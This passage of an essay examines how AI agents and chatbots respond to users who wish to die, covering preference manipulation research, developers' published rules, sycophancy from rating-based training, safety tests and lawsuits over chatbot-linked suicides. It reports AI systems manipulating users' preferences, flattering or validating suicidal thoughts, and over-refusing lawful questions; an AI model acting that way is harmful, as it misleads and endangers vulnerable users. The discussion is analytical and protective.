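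The result is sensitive to the assumed numbers. If 8% of the requests were mistakes instead of 10%, waiting for the first year would have a benefit of 4.0 and a harm of 4.6, so the agent would not wait at all. Nobody knows the real share, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that an agent could not learn it from people's behaviour alone. If better care halved the harm of waiting, the second year would have a benefit of 2.6 and a harm of 2.4, so the agent should wait for that year too. If people spent the year on a waiting list and nobody learned anything, the delay would have no benefit.

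The rule also assumes that a sincere person loses nothing by dying. If some of the 90% would have come to value their later years, acting does more harm than the rule accounts for.

Even on its own terms, the rule has the agent bring about five wrongful deaths for every hundred requests. Anyone who finds this unacceptable may think that 100 is too low a cost. Raising it lengthens the delay:

| Cost of a wrongful death | Years of delay | Wrongful deaths per 100 requests |
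|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 0.0006 |
| Infinite | The agent never acts | 0 |

Halving the number of mistakes still leaves some chance of one, and any chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite harm from delay. The agent would therefore keep refusing, however long Ruth waited and however much she suffered.

### An agent that always refuses

Treating Ruth's wrongful death as infinitely bad is a poor way to reach this result, because it affects far more than requests to die. Driving her to see her sister carries a small risk of a fatal crash. The agent would therefore refuse to drive her anywhere unless staying at home was at least as dangerous, regardless of everything else she cares about.

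A simple rule that the agent may not kill limits what the agent does without requiring it to minimise every risk to Ruth's life. An agent with this rule could take her to her sister's, respect her refusal of a treatment, and devote any amount of effort to relieving her suffering.

Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* imagines refusal without such limits. A computer that must not allow human beings to come to harm gains almost complete control over the physical world. It gives people nearly anything they ask for, but it will not let them die. The story challenges the belief that refusal is always the safe choice. The computer prevents every irreversible death, but people who would once have died of old age must now go on living, even if they want to die after centuries.

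Their situation is very different from Ruth's. If her agent refuses to bring about her death, she will still die one day, and other people can still respond to her request under whatever laws apply. Most of the older Dutch people who reported a lasting death wish had a natural death in mind, which an ordinary agent's refusal would not prevent. Prime Intellect is disturbing largely because it has the power to decide for everyone and forever. That is a reason not to give one machine such power, but it does not show that an agent with ordinary powers should be willing to kill.

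Refusal can still do harm, so the agent cannot treat it as a complete answer. If Ruth's pain continues for ten years, the agent has avoided a wrongful death but has not given her what she needed. An agent that will never agree to her request has even more reason to address what led her to make it.

### Rest or annihilation

If the agent could suspend Ruth, she would have no experiences and would not age, and the agent could wake her unharmed at any time. No such technology exists, but the idea helps separate two things she might mean by wanting to be dead.

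If Ruth wants rest, suspension gives her as much of it as death would, since she experiences nothing in either case. Rest is what most suicidal people want, if Shneidman was right. Suspension would not satisfy a wish for annihilation, because she would still exist and might come back.

The difference matters for the desire theory too. Under the concurrence condition, a wish to be dead can't be satisfied. But people seem to keep many of their desires while they sleep. If Ruth kept hers during suspension, she could get the rest she wanted while still wanting it. Rest would also pass Overvold's test, since she has to exist to rest.

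Her accepting the offer would be better evidence of what she wants than her refusing it. If she gladly accepted suspension and asked the agent to wake her when there was a treatment that worked, she would not want to be dead for its own sake. If she refused, she might want annihilation, but she might also dread waking up to the same life, distrust whoever would be in charge of waking her, or not want her family to spend years waiting. To find out, the agent could change the offer and promise to wake her only once her pain was curable and her home secure. If she then accepted, her objection had been to the life she expected to wake up to.

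Even as a compromise, suspension would harm Ruth. She would miss her sister's children growing up, and if nobody ever woke her, she would lose as much as if she had died. An agent should not use it to avoid admitting that it had ended her life. Asking Ruth whether she would accept suspension is more useful than the device itself would be. If she would settle for a year of oblivion, she is asking for relief, and the agent can look for forms of relief that exist, such as better treatment or time away from the demands that are exhausting her.

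### Changing what she wants

An agent that aims to satisfy preferences could also avoid the conflict by changing Ruth's preference. If it could make her want to live, it would no longer need to satisfy a wish to die.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a machine can have an incentive to change what a person wants, even when nobody intended it. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates this at first and scores it at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores the same thing at +100 each time. If the system maximises the sum of his scores as he gives them, and looks more than two steps ahead, it does best by converting him. Bob will be satisfied with the result, though his earlier self would have been appalled.

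The same numbers could also fit a treatment that Ruth dislikes at first and is later glad of. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can make the influence seem desirable while the mathematics stays the same. The agent therefore cannot tell from the scores whether it is treating her or manipulating her.

They compare eight aims that a machine could have when people's preferences change. Applied to Ruth, these have the following consequences:

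| What the agent tries to satisfy | What this could mean for Ruth |
|---|---|
| Her wishes at each moment | It changes her wish if her later satisfaction makes up for her objections. |
| Her wishes at the end | It may use any means that she would approve of afterwards. |
| Her wishes at the start | It holds her to the wish to die, even after she changes her mind. |
| The wishes she would have had without the agent | It has little reason to help her recover if she would not have recovered alone. |
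| Her wishes at each moment, without altering their natural course | It may not treat her depression if this would change her wish. |
| Her wishes at the next step only | It may comfort her now in a way that harms her later. |
| One privileged set of wishes, such as her informed ones | Somebody has to decide which set that is. |
| Only what none of her possible selves would think worse than inaction | It may be unable to do anything. |

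Carroll and colleagues conclude that each aim either allows influence that people would not want or makes the machine too cautious. The third aim is particularly dangerous here. They describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user, Charlie, wants at the start. It then keeps encouraging the unhealthy thought patterns he endorsed then, although he would have come to question them.

The last aim, which is their own proposal, looks more promising. Both the Ruth who wants to die and the Ruth who might recover would probably welcome less pain, so the agent could treat it. It could not bring about her death, because the Ruth who might recover would object. But suppose she will die unless somebody steps in. The Ruth who wants to die may prefer that the agent do nothing, and under this rule her objection forbids a rescue. Inaction is a reasonable baseline for a system that recommends videos, but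 it can be the worst option when someone is in danger.

### Treatment and manipulation

Tan and colleagues distinguish several ways preferences change. People learn new facts, discover what they enjoy, and reflect on what they care about. They also adapt to what is available to them, sometimes under oppression or addiction. An agent can treat a later preference as better informed if it came from learning or reflection, but not if it came from adaptation or drift. If Ruth stopped asking to die only because she had given up hope that anyone would listen, the agent would have no reason to count the change as an improvement.

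Treatment for depression does not fit neatly into either group. A drug may change what Ruth wants without teaching her anything. But if it restores her ability to enjoy company and picture next year, she can learn and reflect as she used to. The agent can explain this before she decides, including how likely the treatment is to weaken her wish to die. If she then accepts, she has agreed to both the change and the method, and she can stop if she doesn't like what is happening.

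Suppose the agent instead sends Ruth invented messages from her sister, or hides her friends' bad news so that the world looks kinder. She may end up wanting to live just as much, and may even be grateful. But the method works only while she doesn't know about it, because it relies on false beliefs she would reject if she found out. Her gratitude is weak evidence in the agent's favour, since Bob was satisfied too. Honest persuasion doesn't require hiding anything from her. The agent can tell her that it hopes she will live, remind her what she used to love, and ask her sister to visit.

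Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a formal test: a machine manipulates or overrides someone when it pushes her into situations where her actions serve her own values badly. This captures what is wrong with exploiting a person's weaknesses. But to apply the test, the agent must already know which of Ruth's actions express her values and which are mistakes, and their theorem shows that it can't learn this from her behaviour alone.

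Tan and colleagues would stop trying to match a person's preferences. They propose that a general assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. This leaves the standards open, and people who disagree about assisted dying will disagree about some of them. They might agree more easily that a good assistant offers treatment openly and does not secretly change what its user wants. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that people usually manage to help, in ways most of us accept, others whose preferences change, without any theory of which preferences should count.

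A person can also authorise influence in advance, much as Daniel asked his sister to stay with him. Daniel could ask an agent to remind him of his reasons to live if he is in crisis. The agent would be trying to change what he wants at that moment, but by a method he chose when he was calm.

Like McMahan's teenager, Ruth might not want to become someone with different values, and so might refuse treatment because it could make her want to live. The agent can tell her that people often dread who they will become and are later glad of the change. It can offer a short trial of the treatment, or put her in touch with someone who once felt the same. If she still says no, it should keep the offer open and go on relieving whatever she will let it relieve. Whether doctors may ever treat her without her consent depends on mental-health law and her capacity to decide. The agent may not respond to her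 refusal by secretly changing her mind.

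## What chatbots are built to do when a user wants to die

Ruth's agent has worked for her for years, but a chatbot may have only what a user has typed in the past ten minutes. Its developer has to decide in advance how it should reply to everyone who says they want to die.

The best-known estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society put the number at 1.2 million people a week.

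That figure doesn't measure how many people are in danger. The same person may be counted week after week, so we can't multiply it by 52 to get a yearly total, and it misses people who only hint at what they feel. Rare events are also hard to count. Suppose a detector flags 99% of the conversations it is looking for and wrongly flags 1% of the others (these rates are invented). Among 800 million users, it would correctly flag about 1.2 million and wrongly flag about 8 million, so about one flag in eight would be right. A company that alerted someone's family or the police at every flag would mostly be reporting people who were in no danger.

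### The developers' published rules

OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 edition gives every instruction a level of authority. "Root" rules have the most, and no user or outside developer can override them. Many of the other rules are defaults that a user can change.

The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is a root rule, so Ruth could not lift it by showing that her wish was lasting, informed and her own. It applies whether a user states the risk plainly or shows it indirectly, and the assistant should urge anyone in imminent danger to get help immediately.

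Under OpenAI's default guidance on mental health, the assistant should acknowledge what the user feels and help her explore it, without judging her, diagnosing her or promising that everything will be fine. It should never change the subject or end the conversation. One reply that OpenAI marks as wrong does little more than state that the assistant isn't a therapist and give her a helpline.

OpenAI has revised the document several times since. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Under these, the assistant should refuse to role-play self-harm with a teenager or help to conceal harm, and should encourage the teenager to involve parents or trusted adults. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The announcement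 mentions changes to some defaults but none to the ban on encouraging self-harm (reprinted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, relies more on the model's judgement and less on ranked rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests. It says she can rely on Claude in ways she would endorse on reflection. If she relies on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while helping her find other sources.

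A user can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when she talks about her troubles, but only if she shows no signs of risk. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should always be willing to direct them to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever the business that built the product has told it to do.

Askell and colleagues also hold that if someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, Claude should generally favour her autonomy over her welfare. This principle fits risky activities like skydiving much better than it fits Ruth's request, even though suicide is legal in many countries. Applying it to suicide would conflict with what the constitution requires when a life is at risk.

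Neither company has adopted a theory of well-being, but their rules resemble different accounts of which preferences count:

| Rule | Whose rule | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Do what the user asks on ordinary matters | Both | Satisfying present wants |
| Encourage only the kinds of reliance she would endorse on reflection | Anthropic | Satisfying endorsed wishes |
| Support her ties to other people, even if she sees the chatbot as a companion | OpenAI | Protecting her long-term good |
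| Never encourage or enable self-harm | OpenAI | Protection whatever she wishes |
| Offer emergency information when a life is at risk | Anthropic | Protection whatever she wishes |

So both developers let the user's wishes decide most things, but not when her life is at stake. They don't first try to establish whether death would be good for her. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for explicit rules partly on the grounds that a model can rely only on what it observes in the conversation, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what other safeguards she has. That argument would hold even if the desire theory of well-being were true and some deaths did benefit the people who wanted them.

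### Training for approval

Published rules describe how a developer intends a chatbot to behave, but training determines its actual behaviour. A model trained on users' ratings of its replies learns to produce replies that people like at the moment they read them.

Anthropic uses the word "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

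Suppose Ruth writes one night that nothing will ever help her. A reply that agrees with her might please 70% of people in her state, and one that gently questions the claim might please 60%. A month later, only 20% would still be glad of the first reply, but 80% would be glad of the second. If training gives a weight *w* to the immediate ratings and 1 − *w* to the later ones, the replies score

agreeing: 0.7*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.2 + 0.5*w*

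questioning: 0.6*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.2*w*.

With these invented figures, agreeing scores higher only if *w* is above about 0.86, so even a modest weight on people's later judgement would favour the better reply. But later ratings are harder to collect than immediate ones, and a developer that trains on ratings may therefore in effect set *w* to 1.

Developers know about the problem. OpenAI has committed to optimising replies to benefit users, not to keep them on the product when that does them no good. On the day it published the new Model Spec, it also announced an update to make GPT-6 less flattering to people who use ChatGPT for free, on the cheaper Go plan or without signing in. Neither step shows how the models treat someone in despair, so we need tests to find out.

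### What the tests have found

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that an October 2025 update raised the share of ChatGPT's replies that followed OpenAI's rules from 77% to 91% in OpenAI's own tests of conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

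Long conversations are harder for chatbots to handle than single messages. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86% of simulated conversations with several turns. The rate was 70% when it had to continue real conversations that older versions of Claude had begun, some of which had gone badly. This may be because a model tends to stay consistent with what it seems to have said already. OpenAI has since trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs across a conversation, because a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something else after earlier signs of distress.

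Independent researchers have begun to run similar tests. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes a test designed by clinicians, suicide-prevention experts and AI developers, and applies it to models from four of the main providers. One program plays users with different levels of risk, and another scores the chatbot's replies against the clinicians' criteria. Researchers can run many conversations this way without exposing anyone to harm, but the results depend on whether the program scores replies as a clinician would. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared the program's scores with clinicians' scores and found that they largely agreed. This agreement does not show whether the simulated users behave like real ones.

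*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) also uses simulated users, and follows them through several stages of a crisis. In one set of examples, a program plays a teenage girl with suicidal thoughts. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 recognised the risk in their first reply and showed none of the warning signs that the researchers call red flags. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one red flag by its eleventh turn. Grok 4.3 had one at its twentieth, when it gave her crisis lines but also validated her suicidal thoughts.

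Four examples are too few to rank the models, especially since two come from the start of a conversation and two from much later. But Grok's reply shows why a test should check more than whether a chatbot mentions a helpline. In another example, the chatbot's emotional closeness made the user more dependent on it and made suicidal thoughts seem normal. The researchers conclude that we should ask whether a reply enables harm, since even a warm one can.

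A cold reply can also be harmful. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on three collections of messages in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They varied whether the models were told that a message expressed suicidal thoughts and whether the models were given a protocol written by clinicians. When the models had neither, the riskiest replies came mostly from models that paid too little attention to what the person had disclosed, and some came from models that refused to engage.

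Goel and colleagues studied the internal workings of six language models to see why they refuse. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and researchers can find a direction in which shifting those numbers makes the model more likely to refuse. The same direction may lead models both to refuse harmful requests and to turn away people who disclose suicidal thoughts. If so, a model may respond to someone who says she wants to die much as it does to someone asking for help with a crime.

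When the researchers suppressed the refusal, or told the models that the message was about suicide, the models engaged more, but their replies were not reliably safer and were sometimes riskier. Developers therefore have to teach a model what to do when it engages, as well as when to refuse.

### Lawsuits

Several families have accused chatbot companies of contributing to a death. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that Adam had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

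More suits have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's claim that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two suits over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, which allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions. A California court has consolidated the case of Soelberg's mother with a dozen others against OpenAI. In April 2026 a federal judge let Soelberg's own case proceed at the same time, but did not rule on whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

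On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents families, announced three new suits against OpenAI. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he began by asking ChatGPT about Stoicism after deciding to read Marcus Aurelius. His parents allege that over three months it steered him towards nihilism and reinforced harmful ideas about life and death, although it had his age. They also allege that he asked it directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that OpenAI alerted nobody.

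These are the family's claims, and OpenAI may dispute them. They raise a hard question about when a chatbot should alert other people. The 2025 Model Spec includes an example of overstepping in which an assistant itself contacts the police for a user who is frightened of a stranger outside. False alarms can also do harm, particularly to a teenager who is not safe at home. But the case for telling a parent is much stronger when a child has plainly said that he wants to die. Since September 2025, OpenAI has offered alerts in some such cases to parents who link their accounts to their children's.

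The earliest prominent case involved Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle her case and several others, which left her allegations unproven.

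We can learn from lawsuits how a chatbot behaved in a particular case, but not how often chatbots do harm. People whom a chatbot has helped through a bad night have no reason to sue, and nobody can observe how a person's last months would have gone without the chatbot.

### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs through humanlike conversation. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

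From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they have made, without identifying anyone. This count will be useful, but it will not show whether the referrals helped. Grok's reply to the simulated girl would presumably have counted as a referral. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages.

New York has required companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services since November 2025. In August 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, though licensed professionals may still use it for administrative and some supporting tasks.

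These laws apply regardless of whether the user's wish is lasting or endorsed. If Ruth tells a companion chatbot in California that she wants to die, she should get a referral, just as someone in a sudden crisis would.

### A crisis and a lawful question

Many people who mention wanting to die are not in crisis. A woman with terminal cancer in Oregon may want to know whether she qualifies for assisted dying. A son may want to understand what his father has asked his doctor for, and a student may be writing an essay on Epicurus. These people need clear answers, while someone in crisis first needs company and safety.

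The published rules allow for this difference. The 2025 Model Spec gives the legality of euthanasia as an example of a moral question on which the assistant should explain the relevant laws, norms and points of view without taking a side. A chatbot that follows this guidance can explain how Oregon's law works or set out the arguments for and against it.

Earlier chatbots answered questions about suicide less openly. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, put 30 such questions, 100 times each, to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that are now out of date. Clinicians had sorted the questions by risk. ChatGPT and Claude always gave direct answers to the lowest-risk questions and never to the highest-risk ones. Gemini was the least likely to answer directly, even when asked about national statistics.

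Some people would still prefer one protective rule for everyone who brings up their own death. A chatbot can't tell from a few sentences which group a user belongs to, and someone in crisis could claim any exception made for novelists or philosophers. The Habib complaint suggests that someone interested in philosophy can also be in crisis. A mistake about someone in crisis may be fatal, while the woman in Oregon can get her answer from her doctor.

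The complaint against this rule is that it treats her as a danger to herself for asking about a legal option. She may be too embarrassed to ask her doctor, or her doctor may disapprove. If the chatbot answers every question with a helpline number, she learns nothing about that option and may conclude that nobody will discuss her death with her. The studies of patients near the end of life found that some people who speak of wanting to die mainly want others to listen. The rule may also fail people in crisis, who could learn to keep quiet about what they feel.

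Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the reply that would be best overall. Suppose that 1,000 people ask how Oregon's law works, and that 30 of them are in danger. Refusing would fail the other 970 and leave the 30 without support. An accurate answer that includes the safeguards and the alternatives, and asks how the person is doing, would serve nearly everyone. A request for a way to die is different because answering it could lead to the deaths of some of the 30, and the 970 don't need the answer, since doctors handle that part of a lawful assisted death.

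The protective rule therefore works best when it limits what a chatbot does rather than what it will discuss. The chatbot should never help or encourage anyone to end their life, and it should not say that someone's life is no longer worth living. Within those limits, it can talk about laws, palliative care, Epicurus and the user's own reasons. If it is unsure whether a user is asking about herself, it can ask her kindly and keep talking to her whatever she answers.

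Under this arrangement, an adult who has a lasting, considered wish to die and would qualify for assisted dying gets no more practical help from the chatbot than someone who would not qualify. She loses little where assisted dying is lawful, because the decision belongs to her and her doctors. Where it is unlawful, she loses more if she believes she is entitled to help, but a chatbot would be a very poor judge of whether she is.

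### What a clinician has that a chatbot lacks

A doctor who assesses a request for assisted dying knows who the patient is and can read her medical history. Under Oregon's law, a second doctor must confirm her diagnosis and her ability to decide. A chatbot usually has no proof of a user's identity, age or illness. It can't see that a user has lost weight, or arrange a blood test for a thyroid problem that might explain her low mood.

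Unlike a clinic, a chatbot is available at three in the morning, and it may talk to someone for longer than any doctor could. But a clinician can arrange to see the patient next week, and will notice if she doesn't come. When a user closes the window, the chatbot usually can't find out whether she is safe. The waiting periods in assisted-dying laws depend on the kind of follow-up a clinician can arrange.

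A clinician can also consult colleagues, which Claude often can't do, according to Askell et al. They add that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. A flaw in a popular chatbot can therefore affect everyone who sends it a similar message, whereas one doctor's poor judgement harms her own patients.

Finally, clinicians are accountable. They must keep records, a regulator can take away their licences, and in the Netherlands a review committee examines every reported assisted death. A chatbot has no licence, and although its developer can face a lawsuit or a penalty, the families' cases show how long a court can take even to consider whether a chatbot's replies contributed to a death.

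Clinicians make mistakes too, as the disagreements in the Dutch psychiatric cases show. When OpenAI asked mental-health experts to rate ChatGPT's replies, the experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If trained people who can read the whole conversation differ this often about what to say, a chatbot should not decide by itself that someone's wish to die is sound. It can keep talking with the person, ask what has become unbearable, and help them reach someone who can do more.
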